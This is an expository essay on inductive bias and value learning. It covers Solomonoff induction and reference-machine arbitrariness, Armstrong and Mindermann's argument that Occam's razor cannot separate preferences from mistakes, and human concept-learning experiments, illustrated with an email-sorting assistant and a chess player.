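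Sterkenburg then explains that the Solomonoff prior converges because every computable hypothesis starts with some weight above zero. Any prior with that feature converges, including one that starts with most of its weight on grue or on some million-bit program. He also cites a theorem that one can define the same class of predictors from distributions other than the fair-coin weights 2^−L, and then the interpretation in terms of short descriptions no longer applies. The convergence guarantee therefore gives no particular support to Occam's razor.

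Sterkenburg argues that even treating Solomonoff's learner as an ideal for practical systems to approximate rules out no computable method, because every such method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine. The advice would exclude some methods if there were independent arguments for one machine, but he writes that such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". He makes a similar point about experiments that find a simplicity bias in neural networks, such as those in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), whose discussion treats the philosophical question as open.

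Sterkenburg seems right that the mathematics doesn't justify a preference for simplicity. But a bias can work well without a mathematical justification, and developers would be satisfied with a language in which the concepts people care about happen to have short descriptions. The replies to the two-language problem are more promising as claims about which languages describe those concepts briefly.

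### Are real languages arbitrary?

Rathmanner and Hutter call machines like Müller's a "philosophical nuisance" that arises only in contrived examples. They would count a machine as natural if some agreed reference machine can run its programs with a short interpreter. Müller's second computer fails this test, because the interpreter would have to contain all million bits of s.

Translating the language with "grue" and "bleen" takes little more than two definitions of 15 bits each, while an interpreter between LISP and Python is far longer. A standard loose enough to count both LISP and Python as natural therefore also allows the grue language, and with it the emerald reversal. To settle cases like this one, the reply would need to show that natural machines agree to within a few bits on the lengths of the competing rules.

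It would also need a reference machine. Leike and Hutter object that the short-interpreter test only moves the choice to that machine, and Rathmanner and Hutter admit that using the most natural machine as the reference is circular. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people settle on one minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that each person picks because they expect others to pick it. They could then write programs in any language, provided they count the interpreter's length. If the machine allows short interpreters, the exact choice matters little for the general bounds. Agreeing on a machine would stop people from arguing about constants, but it wouldn't make the mailbox owner's rule shorter than its rivals.

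Müller tried to find a reference computer for measuring simplicity without choosing one by convention. In his example, an unnatural computer can simulate a natural one with one extra bit, while the natural one needs a million bits to simulate the unnatural one. He imagined a random walk in which universal computers simulate one another, hoping that it would spend most of its time at the natural ones. He proved that over the set of all computers the walk never settles into a stable distribution. It does for some restricted sets, but for each of those there is an equally good set in which the objects have different names, as when Goodman swaps green for grue. Müller argues that any other attempt to find a reference computer will leave the same ambiguity.

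Physical hardware seems to offer a less arbitrary measure of simplicity. A camera can detect green directly, while a grue detector also needs a clock. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes the universe itself as the reference machine, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. This is a good answer for emeralds, and it gives Swinburne's objection to grue a physical form. But it would help with intent only if the concepts that small machines can compute were also the ones people tend to mean. Steiner's example of potassium-40, which is physically simple but hard to teach, suggests otherwise.

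Human languages aren't arbitrary either. They have short words for what speakers often need to mention, and none has a basic word for grue. This is Goodman's entrenchment again, and it does favor the concepts people use. But the reply works only if the machine's internal language resembles a human one and the owner's rule is short even in her own language, which the approval rule may not be. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* reports that Solomonoff rejected an objective reference machine because it contained no prior information, and considered subjectivity a necessary feature of his theory.

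### Concepts that pay their way in prediction

Perhaps a concept that helps predict many things will be short in any reasonable language, because a learner that compresses its experience will give it a name. "Green" is useful for predicting ripeness, wavelengths and traffic. A theory in which emeralds turn blue in 2036 while chemistry stays the same would need an exception with a date in it, and the extra bits would count against grue. This seems the best of the replies, because it ties a concept's length to its usefulness for prediction.

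The claim that one rule is simpler in every reasonable language depends on which languages count as reasonable. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the practice in algorithmic information theory is to prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. A comparison between two particular rules never meets that standard, because Müller's trick can give either one a short description. Claiming only that the rule is simpler in "most" languages requires deciding how much weight each language gets. Leike and Hutter prove that mixing another computable prior into a universal one gives a universal prior again, so averaging over languages amounts to choosing one more language. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) likewise concludes that if some class of machines is especially good for induction, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights. The exception with a date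 in it also makes a rule longer only in a language whose words for wavelength and chemistry don't change in 2036 too.

A rule can also be useful for prediction without being what somebody meant. "Never answered" predicts a lot about a message, including whether the owner will read it. The reply holds only if the intended rule beats such rivals, which depends on what else the learner has to predict. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving the learner all available scientific knowledge before its examples, which can shorten any hypothesis that draws on that knowledge. For a learner that already has a model of people, the approval rule might take only a few bits to describe. The same knowledge may also shorten the rivals, so the comparison depends on how much it shortens each rule.

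Among rules that fit the examples equally well, the odds depend only on the lengths L in the learner's language:

P(intended) / P(rival) = 2^(L(rival) − L(intended))

An intended rule that is slightly shorter than each rival may still get less than half the probability if the learner weighs all the rules together. For example, if the intended rule is 10 bits long and fifty rivals that all disagree with it are 15 bits long each, the intended rule gets only 39% of the probability.

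Suppose a mail program has a reply counter, so the never-answered rule takes 4 bits to write, while the approval rule takes 200 bits in full. The odds against the approval rule are then 2^196 to 1. With the same 5% error rate as before, each message the owner keeps from a sender she has never answered shifts the odds toward approval by a factor of 19, or about 4.2 bits. She would need to keep 47 such messages before the approval rule became more likely. If the program already has a model of her and can refer to the approval rule in 10 bits, the odds against it are only 64 to 1, and two such messages are enough. Last month's 20 newsletters include none, so given those examples, a preference for simplicity selects the rule she meant only if it is the shorter of the two in the program's own language.

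## Can simplicity separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

The mailbox owner in the earlier examples mislabeled 5% of her mail at random, and a learner can average out random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes. If she deletes every overdue bill unread, she may want the bills gone, or she may be avoiding bills she would rather deal with. The deleted messages are the same either way, so the learner has to decide which parts of her behavior reflect her goals and which reflect her failure to reach them.

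Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that a preference for simplicity can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They presented their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018. Part of their argument is a proof, and part is a conjecture that a critic has disputed.

### Planners and rewards

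Armstrong and Mindermann's setup has three parts. A *policy* π gives the action a person takes in every possible situation. A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if p(R) = π. They make the learner's job as easy as possible by giving it the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

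A chess player moves her knight to safety when a nearby bishop attacks it, but when the bishop attacks from the far end of a long diagonal, she plays something else and loses the knight. Most people watching would guess that she overlooks distant bishops. If these are the only two kinds of position, and she can only save the knight or leave it, at least five pairs of what she wants and how she chooses moves reproduce her play exactly.

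| Explanation | Reward, bishop close (save / leave) | Reward, bishop far (save / leave) | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to keep the knight and blunders | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher reward if the bishop is close, the lower if it is far |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Always picks the higher reward |
| She wants the opposite of what she does | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Always picks the lower reward |
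| She wants nothing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Saves if close and leaves if far, whatever the rewards |
| She wants to lose the knight and blunders | −1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | Picks the lower reward if the bishop is close, the higher if it is far |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations *degenerate* pairs, which can be built for any policy π. A planner that perfectly maximizes reward reproduces π when given the reward R_π, which is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A planner that perfectly minimizes reward does the same when given −R_π. A planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π can be paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

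A machine built to help this player would warn her about distant bishops if it accepted the first explanation. On the second it would let the knight go, and on the last it would try to give her knights away in every position. Her play doesn't restrict the reward at all, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and makes her moves. The machine can't remove the risk by acting cautiously either. In a single position with two moves and rewards from −1 to 1, its worst possible loss is 2. Some reward function makes it lose the full 2 if it always picks the same move, or 1 on average if it tosses a coin. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that, in general, any way of acting risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

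### Why the degenerate pairs are short

None of this is surprising while every planner is allowed. No-free-lunch results usually lose their force once a learner prefers simple hypotheses, so Armstrong and Mindermann tried that next, measuring a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

1. Running a compatible planner on its reward produces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
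2. A program for the policy turns into a degenerate pair with a few extra lines. For R_π, those lines run the policy on the position and return 1 if the move matches and 0 if it doesn't. The perfect planner is a loop that finds the largest number.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

Here c is the number of bits needed for the conversions. Since complexity depends on the language, Armstrong and Mindermann concede that in some contrived language the intended pair has the one-symbol program "0". They prove the result for languages in which the conversions take few bits, and argue that any reasonable language is like that. They also prove that if (p, R) is compatible, then negating both parts gives another compatible pair whose complexity is within c bits of the original. "She wants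 to keep the knight and blunders" and "she wants to lose the knight and blunders" are related in this way.

Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. A limit on the complexity of the reward alone favors the pair with no reward, and a limit on the planner alone favors the perfect planner with R_π. If running time is counted as well as length, the pair with no reward is still about as simple as the policy itself. Some people proposed that the planner and the reward should be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could then use one degenerate pair in some positions and another in the rest.

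### Why more games do not help

More games eliminate some explanations. "She wants to lose every knight and never errs" fails the first time she saves one. But all the compatible pairs of goals and errors predict the same move in every position, so no record of her games, past or future, changes their relative odds. Green and grue, by contrast, make different predictions after 2036.

Physics has rival theories like this too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation favors general relativity over this theory, but that doesn't matter for predicting an eclipse, because both theories give the same answer. It does matter for a machine that maximizes somebody's reward, because the compatible pairs differ in what that reward is.

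A natural test is to point out the bishop and see whether the player then saves her knight. Even if she does, that doesn't prove she had overlooked the bishop, because a perfect planner who wants to lose knights to distant bishops, except when someone has mentioned the bishop, would do the same. She might also say that she blundered. When a commenter suggested using such statements, Armstrong replied that making a statement is another action, and that a learner needs some assumption about when people are telling the truth.

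In a comment on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a reader imagines a tournament of chess programs with secret goals, including one that would rather capture a rook and get checkmated than draw without capturing one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand as their own example. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and think, judging by the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, judging by his confidence, that she will probably lose.

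Looking inside Alice might settle it. One program for her estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. But looking inside works only if the variable labeled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and neurons aren't labeled. In practice people would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting that evidence already requires many assumptions about how people work.

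### The premise in dispute

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are short, but simplicity favors them only if the intended pair is longer. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits, each degenerate pair takes 20 bits more, and the intended pair takes 500 bits more. The Solomonoff prior then favors each degenerate pair over the intended one by 2^480 to 1. If the intended pair is instead the shortest, the prior favors it over each degenerate pair by 2^20 to 1, about a million to one.

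Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is longer, and they give three arguments. First, a reasonable account of a person has to quantify their biases and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgments of what counts as irrational vary between cultures and even within one person, so any account contains choices that the behavior doesn't determine. Third, people have looked for a simple way to read goals from behavior for thousands of years without finding one.

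A critique posted on the Alignment Forum accepts that the degenerate pairs are short but rejects these arguments. The critic argues that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, which is what matters. The intended pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, so the extra information doesn't make it longer. The search for it may be long, but physicists are also still searching for the laws of nature. The critic adds that the same argument would work equally well against physics, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless there, even though one could describe the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, or with initial conditions that list every event and a law that does nothing.

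Chess favors the critic's argument. A table of a player's moves in every position would be enormous, so the shortest program that reproduces her play probably includes a goal, a search a few moves deep and some blind spots. Each degenerate pair would have to contain that program and add a wrapper.

In his reply, Armstrong agrees that the formal support is much stronger for the claim that the degenerate pairs are short than for the claim that the intended pair is long. But he thinks the intended pair must include a *bias function*, a record of how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Unless some short program can derive this record from the policy, the intended pair is longer than the policy. He allows that such a program might exist but counts the failure to find one as evidence against it. The degenerate pairs need almost no such record. In the chess case, the program for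 the player's moves may include a search that stops after three moves, but it doesn't have to specify whether stopping there reflects a failing or a reasonable wish to save effort.

Armstrong also explains why the critic's hypothesis is so appealing. People have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others, which makes the split between goals and mistakes simple for them. They can't switch this ability off, so the split always feels simple. But writing it as a program is hard, as with many skills that people find effortless. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and argues that having certain preferences is an interpretation of a person rather than a fact about the world. A commenter there objects that people do like things in an objective sense, because they have the corresponding emotional states.

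The two sides disagree about whether the intended pair is substantially longer than the shortest compatible one. The critic seems right that the paper doesn't establish this. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) made a related complaint, that an earlier draft assumed without justification that the bias function is complex even given the policy, but later found the response convincing. The critic doesn't establish the opposite either, and suspects for other reasons that Occam's razor is insufficient.

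The negated pair matters less to this dispute than Armstrong suggests. He notes that its complexity stays close to that of the intended pair even if the critic is right. Suppose it is 3 bits longer than the intended pair and these are the only two candidates. The intended reward R then has probability 8/9 and −R has 1/9, so the expected reward is 8/9 R − 1/9 R = 7/9 R. A machine that maximizes this still protects the knights. A small advantage in simplicity can therefore be enough, provided the intended pair is among the shortest.

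### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity isn't enough and that a learner also needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. These are an inductive bias about people, and the learner can't get them from observation alone. Armstrong replies to the critic that excluding the three degenerate pairs takes only about two bits. But others nearly as bad take their place, and he expects that someone who kept adding exclusions would end up defining the intended pair by hand.

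Many existing methods assume *noisy rationality*, which means that people choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. This assumption accounts for random mistakes, but it makes regular mistakes look like strong preferences. If, nine times out of ten, the chess player leaves her knight where a distant bishop can take it, the assumption implies that leaving it is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than saving it.

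Economists have met the same difficulty. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin show that choices alone can't rule out that a person would be happiest with a painful death if it were her only option. She would pick cake whenever she had the choice, so her choices would never reveal this. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they address the problem by adding a modest assumption, such as that a person's liking for money doesn't depend on coin flips. Suppose that she accepts worse odds to bet on tails after seeing six heads in a row, and to bet on heads after six tails. No choice of hers could refute the explanation that she simply enjoys betting on a change, but the assumption about money excludes it, so she must believe that the other side is due. Now suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries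 if it is heads. Because she thinks tails is more likely, she evidently prefers blueberries.

The same method would work on the chess player. Before her opponent replies, someone could offer her a bet on whether her knight will survive the next move. If she bets that it will and loses, either she doesn't mind losing money or she didn't see the bishop. The assumption that she does mind is a good model of a normative assumption, because it is short and hard to dispute. But such a bet can only identify mistaken beliefs about things that can be checked, and many failings that matter for intent, such as leaving bills unread, need not involve a false belief.

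Later proposals rely on people's own second thoughts. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests using regret, since someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is describing herself as partly irrational. Nielsen and a coauthor tested a similar idea in a laboratory in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They paid participants to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. When a participant's choices broke a principle she had endorsed, she could reconsider, and many participants changed their choices to fit. This gives a usable rule for simple gambles: an endorsed principle outranks a choice that conflicts with it. The rule still assumes that the answer people give after reconsidering is the better guide to what they want.

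Each of these proposals supplies part of what Armstrong and Mindermann asked for, but only for a limited class of mistakes. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) still treats the general problem as unsolved and describes it in terms of information: the planner and the reward together contain more information than the policy does. If the five explanations of the chess player were equally probable, a learner who could predict all her moves would still lack log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about what she wants.

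People make these judgments about each other all the time, and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share priors they did not learn from observation. A machine might acquire those priors by learning from people. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite two studies that show limits to the agreement. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

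## How do people generalize from a few examples?

To build a machine that shares people's priors, we have to know what those priors are. Psychologists have mostly studied one small part of this, the rule a person forms after seeing a few labeled objects. This is the part that matters for the email assistant, because its owner wants it to interpret her 20 deleted messages roughly as another person would.

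### Short formulas are easier to learn

The small mailbox with three yes/no facts and eight kinds of message has the same structure as the set of objects in a well-known 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. They studied every concept that puts four of the eight objects in a category and leaves four out. These concepts fall into only six types, if two concepts count as the same type when swapping or reversing the facts turns one into the other. In the mailbox, the easiest type to learn would be "delete newsletters", followed by "delete newsletters from senders I have answered, and other mail from senders I haven't". The hardest would be "delete a message if an even number of the three facts is true of it".

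Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) explained this order by length. He wrote each concept as a formula using "and", "or" and "not", shortened it as far as he could, and counted how many times features appeared in it. "Newsletter and answered, or newsletter and not answered" shortens to "newsletter", which has a length of 1. "Newsletter and answered, or not newsletter and not answered" can't be shortened, so its length is 4. By his count, the six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches how difficult people find them relative to each other.

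Feldman then tested 41 types of concept on 215 volunteers, using drawings of amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. For 10 to 20 seconds, the volunteers saw all the possible amoebas together, sorted into members and non-members of an invented species. They then classified all the amoebas from memory. They made more mistakes on concepts with longer formulas, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these factors explained about half the variation in performance.

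The match with the original six types is less exact than it looks, because Feldman's methods of shortening formulas could miss a shorter one. The third type can be written with four mentions instead of six, for example, in the mailbox, as "urgent mail from senders I haven't answered, and mail that is neither urgent nor a newsletter". The second type is just as short, but people find the third harder.

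Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the finding important but noted that it came from a restricted domain, and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of concept. Because the volunteers had also seen the correct label for every amoeba, the experiment shows which complete concepts people can take in and remember, but gives only indirect evidence of which rule they would choose if several fitted. Feldman's later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, goes further and suggests that people may infer the simplest category consistent with their examples.

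Formula length depends on the language, as it did with grue. If "exactly one of" were a basic word alongside "and", "or" and "not", the formula for the hardest type would mention features only three times, fewer than the formulas for some types that people find easier. So the experiments also give some evidence about which language describes human difficulty well, which the mathematics of Kolmogorov complexity does not determine.

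Feldman's volunteers had only three or four features to choose from. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) place his work at the high point of a research tradition that built concepts out of simple perceptual features, as in "large and red and round". A real email has many features and no short list to choose from, so someone learning from it has to decide which ones count.

### Which feature counts

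A child who hears the word "spoon" while looking at a spoon could take it to mean that kind of object, its color, its bowl or that particular spoon. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this kind of puzzle famous. A preference for short formulas doesn't solve it, since "blue", "wooden" and "U-shaped" each mention one feature and so are equally short.

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones found that young children tend to extend a new noun to things of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the *shape bias*. Scientific American describes how an experimenter showed a child a small, blue, wooden, U-shaped toy and called it a "dax". The experimenter then showed the child other toys and asked whether each was a dax. Some had the same shape but a different size or material, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape.

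*Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies by Abdelrahim and Frank, who presented an earlier version in 2024, confirmed that the bias exists but found that its size varied greatly between studies. About 95% of that variation was beyond what sampling error could explain, and much of it seems to come from differences in procedure. The meta-analysis also found strong signs of publication bias (journals may have favored positive results), so the true effect could be smaller. It found no reliable change with age.

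Children may learn to extend names by shape. Larissa Samuelson had 17-month-olds play with objects and hear their names over seven weeks, with the objects in each category sharing a shape. Afterwards these children extended new names by shape, while children without the training did not. The trained children also learned more object names outside the laboratory. Children may learn the same bias from everyday English, because many of their first nouns name solid objects with a typical shape. English grammar is also a clue, since "a dax" suggests an object and "some dax" suggests a substance.

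If children learn the bias from their language and surroundings, people who grow up elsewhere might generalize differently. In one comparison, English- and Mandarin-speaking three-year-olds both extended new words by shape. English-speaking four-year-olds and adults did the same, but Mandarin-speaking four-year-olds and adults extended them by material. Tsimane' speakers in Bolivia, who live with fewer manufactured objects, relied on shape less than English speakers did. These are isolated findings, and the meta-analysis could not show how far the bias varies between languages or cultures because most of its 71 studies tested English-speaking children. An engineer who wanted to copy the human bias would therefore have much less evidence about other groups than about English-speaking toddlers.

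### The number game

The experiments so far show which rules people prefer, but not how they combine those preferences with the examples. The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a way to calculate this in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers up to 100. They saw one or more accepted numbers, supposedly picked at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

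After the single example 16, people rated other numbers fairly evenly, though they rated 8 slightly higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly all the powers of two close to certain and everything else close to impossible. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers within that range or up to two or three beyond it.

"Even numbers" also fits 16, 8, 2 and 64. Tenenbaum explains why people reject it with the *size principle*. If someone draws an example at random from a concept with |h| members, each member has a probability of 1/|h| of being drawn. For n independent examples, all of which belong to the concept, the likelihood is

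P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

When two concepts fit the same n examples, the likelihood ratio favors the smaller one by (size of larger / size of smaller)ⁿ. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and, starting at 2, six powers of two. One example therefore favors "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four examples favor it by about 4,800 to 1. Four even numbers chosen at random would rarely all be powers of two.

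| Concept | Members up to 100 | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 |
| Powers of two except 32 and 4 | 4 | 1 in 256 |

The last two rows show that the size principle can't be the whole explanation. The examples favor "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two" by about 2 to 1, and they favor the rule that also leaves out 4 by about 5 to 1. The concept that fits best is the list of the four examples. If "powers of two" and the three rules that leave out 32, 4 or both started out equally probable, "powers of two" would end up with a probability of 10%. The learner would then think that 32 probably doesn't belong, whereas people are nearly certain that it does.

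Only the prior can exclude these exceptions. If each of them starts out 100 times less probable than "powers of two", then "powers of two" has a probability of 92% after the examples. If 26 random examples contained no 32, the rule without 32 would still become more probable than "powers of two", which seems reasonable because the absence of 32 would by then be suspicious.

Tenenbaum's model includes no concepts with such exceptions. Its 5,083 possible concepts are either ranges of consecutive numbers or familiar properties, such as being odd, square or a multiple of ten. The size principle is a general consequence of random sampling, but he chose these two kinds of concept because they had emerged from an analysis of people's judgments of how similar the digits 0 to 9 are.

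The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A version without the size principle, which treats every concept that fits as equally likely to produce the examples, accounted for 74%. A version that always picks the smallest concept that fits accounted for 47%. The ratings came from only eight people, but a similar model accounted for 98% of the variation in a word-learning task. In that task, people generalized by similarity after one example of a "blicket". After three dalmatians they usually took the word to mean dalmatians, and after three different dogs they took it to mean dogs.

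### Examples that somebody picked

The size principle assumes that the examples were drawn at random from inside the concept. *The Number Game & the Size Principle*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls this strong sampling. The owner's 20 newsletters may not meet this condition. If she took the next 20 messages as they arrived and found that she wanted to delete all of them, her rule didn't affect which messages came up, so the rules that fit stay tied, as in the earlier calculations.

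Now suppose she picked the 20 messages at random from all the mail she wanted deleted, and that half of all newsletters come from senders she has answered. If she meant "delete newsletters", the chance that all 20 would come from senders she had never answered is about one in a million. The size principle would then favor the narrower rule, "delete newsletters from senders she has never answered", by about a million to 1. That rule keeps the bank's warning, but partly by luck. If she had taught the assistant with 20 messages to keep, all from colleagues, the same reasoning would lead it to keep mail from colleagues and delete the rest, including the warning.

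A teacher usually does neither of these things. She picks examples that will help the learner understand, and a learner who knows this can also draw conclusions from the examples she passed over. One way to model such a teacher is to assume that she chooses each possible example with a probability proportional to how well it would work:

P(example | concept) ∝ P(learner infers the concept | example)

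Suppose the assistant considers three rules equally probable: "delete newsletters", "delete mail from senders never answered", and "delete only newsletters from senders never answered". The owner shows it one deleted message, a newsletter from a sender she has never answered. Assume that such newsletters make up half the mail covered by each of the first two rules. If she drew the message at random from the mail her rule covers, the likelihood of drawing such a newsletter is 1/2 under each of the first two rules and 1 under the third, so the third rule ends up with a probability of 50%.

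The narrow rule is more probable if she chose the message to teach. An owner who meant "delete newsletters" could have shown a newsletter from a sender she had answered, which fits only that rule. That example would have made the assistant certain, whereas the message she showed would have given "delete newsletters" only 25%. If she chose between the two in proportion to those probabilities, she would have shown the ambiguous message 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the time. The figure is also 20% for the never-answered rule. The probability of the narrow rule is therefore 1/(1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 71%.

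A teacher can also change what a learner concludes about 32 in the number game. Suppose she is allowed to name numbers that don't belong, and would mention an exception nine times out of ten. If she gives the same four examples and doesn't mention 32, her silence favors the ordinary powers of two over the rule that excludes 32 by 10 to 1. The examples favor the exception by 2 to 1, so the combined odds are about 5 to 1 for the ordinary powers of two, before applying any prior.

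People seem to pay attention to how examples reach them. In word learning, several closely similar examples lead people to a narrow meaning. Lewis and Frank (2018) found that this effect depends on the order of the trials, but not on whether people see the examples together or one after another. They take this as a sign of pragmatics, the inferences people make about why someone is telling them something. This isn't enough to show that people reason about teachers in the way the formula describes.

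This kind of inference is risky for a designer to rely on, because a teacher's silence about a case is evidence of what she meant only if she thought of the case. The mailbox owner said nothing about fraud warnings because they never occurred to her, and she would have said nothing whichever rule she had in mind. An assistant that treated her silence as deliberate would be sure of something she never meant to tell it.

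### What people get wrong together

Abstract puzzles show more clearly which hypotheses people form when nobody gives them a list. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, gave 75 of them to 260 people. Each puzzle has two to six example pairs, and each pair shows a colored grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid by coloring the tiles, with up to three attempts. The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which is also used to test AI systems.

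On average, the 40 people who worked under supervision solved 89.5% of the puzzles, and the 220 who worked online solved 80.1%. The share of the online group who solved a puzzle on their first attempt ranged from 12.3% to 98.4%, depending on the puzzle. Puzzles whose rules combined more concepts were harder, while grid size and the number of colors made no significant difference. This fits Feldman's finding in a richer setting, although here the researchers rated complexity by judgment.

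Many people gave the same wrong answers. In one puzzle, solvers had to add a red segment to complete a rotating pattern. On the first attempt, 54 people in the online group got it right, while 71 gave one of three common wrong answers. Ahn and colleagues counted a wrong answer as common only if at least five people submitted identical grids. With ten colors, even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colorings, so people who produce the same wrong one probably do so for the same reason. In this puzzle and another that involved counting tiles, many of those who gave a common wrong answer reached it about as directly as others reached the right one. They seem to have applied a mistaken rule consistently rather than guessed.

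Ahn and colleagues attribute these shared errors to shared inductive biases. The evidence is indirect, because they inferred people's rules from the grids people colored and never asked anyone to state a rule. Some common answers didn't strictly fit the examples, so underdetermination can't explain them all. People may have overlooked a detail, or been so attached to a rule that they applied it anyway.

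Two hours of practice made people faster but slightly less accurate, so there was no sign that they learned better ways of finding rules. Their existing biases were good enough for most of the puzzles. But in the rotation puzzle, a machine that generalized exactly as people do would have missed the intended concept more often than it found it. The puzzle's author chose that concept, and most of the solvers were trying to guess it, just as a machine would.

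### Extending a concept to new cases

Each grid puzzle has a correct answer that its author knew in advance. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but was writing for himself, considers cases that may have no correct answer. He compares philosophy to generalization after a distribution shift. People have intuitions about how a word such as "knowledge" or "honesty" applies to familiar cases. When an unfamiliar case comes up, they try out a general principle, compare it with their intuitions and revise one or the other.

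Carlsmith thinks it plausible that at least part of this procedure is contingent, meaning that other intelligent beings could extend the same concepts differently without making a mistake. One of his examples is whether to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice may not determine a correct answer, but people may still want the question answered in their own way, even if they can't say exactly what that way is. He therefore speaks of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to know how people would extend a concept, so he thinks the harder part is getting it to extend the concept that way.

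The shape bias is a modest example of the same thing. Nothing about a blue wooden object makes it wrong to extend "dax" by material, as Mandarin-speaking adults apparently do. In Carlsmith's ethical cases, future evidence can't correct the learner either, whereas predictions based on grue would fail in 2036. He leaves open whether some ethical answers are objectively right. If they are, the human way of extending concepts could be mistaken, and a machine that copied it would be mistaken too.

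One objection is that people don't all extend concepts in the same way. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that humans also produced the worldview of the Aztecs, so "human-like" covers a wide range. Carlsmith accepts that people may differ both in their values and in how they would refine them. He treats "whose philosophy?" like the question of whom an AI should be aligned to, and lets the answer depend on the person or group directing the AI.

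### How much agreement the intended concept needs

Making the concept relative to the email assistant's single owner doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person's concepts can shift with the situation. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, cite William Labov's finding that people may call the same vessel a cup, a bowl or a vase, depending on whether they have soup or flowers in mind. The owner may also have no opinion about some kinds of message until one arrives. She is then partly deciding what her rule will be, so no learner could have found the answer in what she meant beforehand.

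When several people supply the examples, they may not have a single rule in mind. Suppose 100 people label mail for an assistant, and all of them would keep the bank's warning, but only 70 would keep the school newsletter. Their intentions determine what the assistant should do with the warning, but not what it should do with the newsletter unless someone also decides, separately from the labels, that the majority wins.

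The 100 people don't need to share a rule for the warning. One may keep it because it is urgent and another because it concerns money. Ilievski and colleagues likewise consider it enough, when people and machines work together, that the results of generalization match human concepts, even if the process differs. Carlsmith allows that an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter. He worries more about concepts such as manipulation, because an advanced AI will meet cases that people can't follow, and small differences could have serious results.

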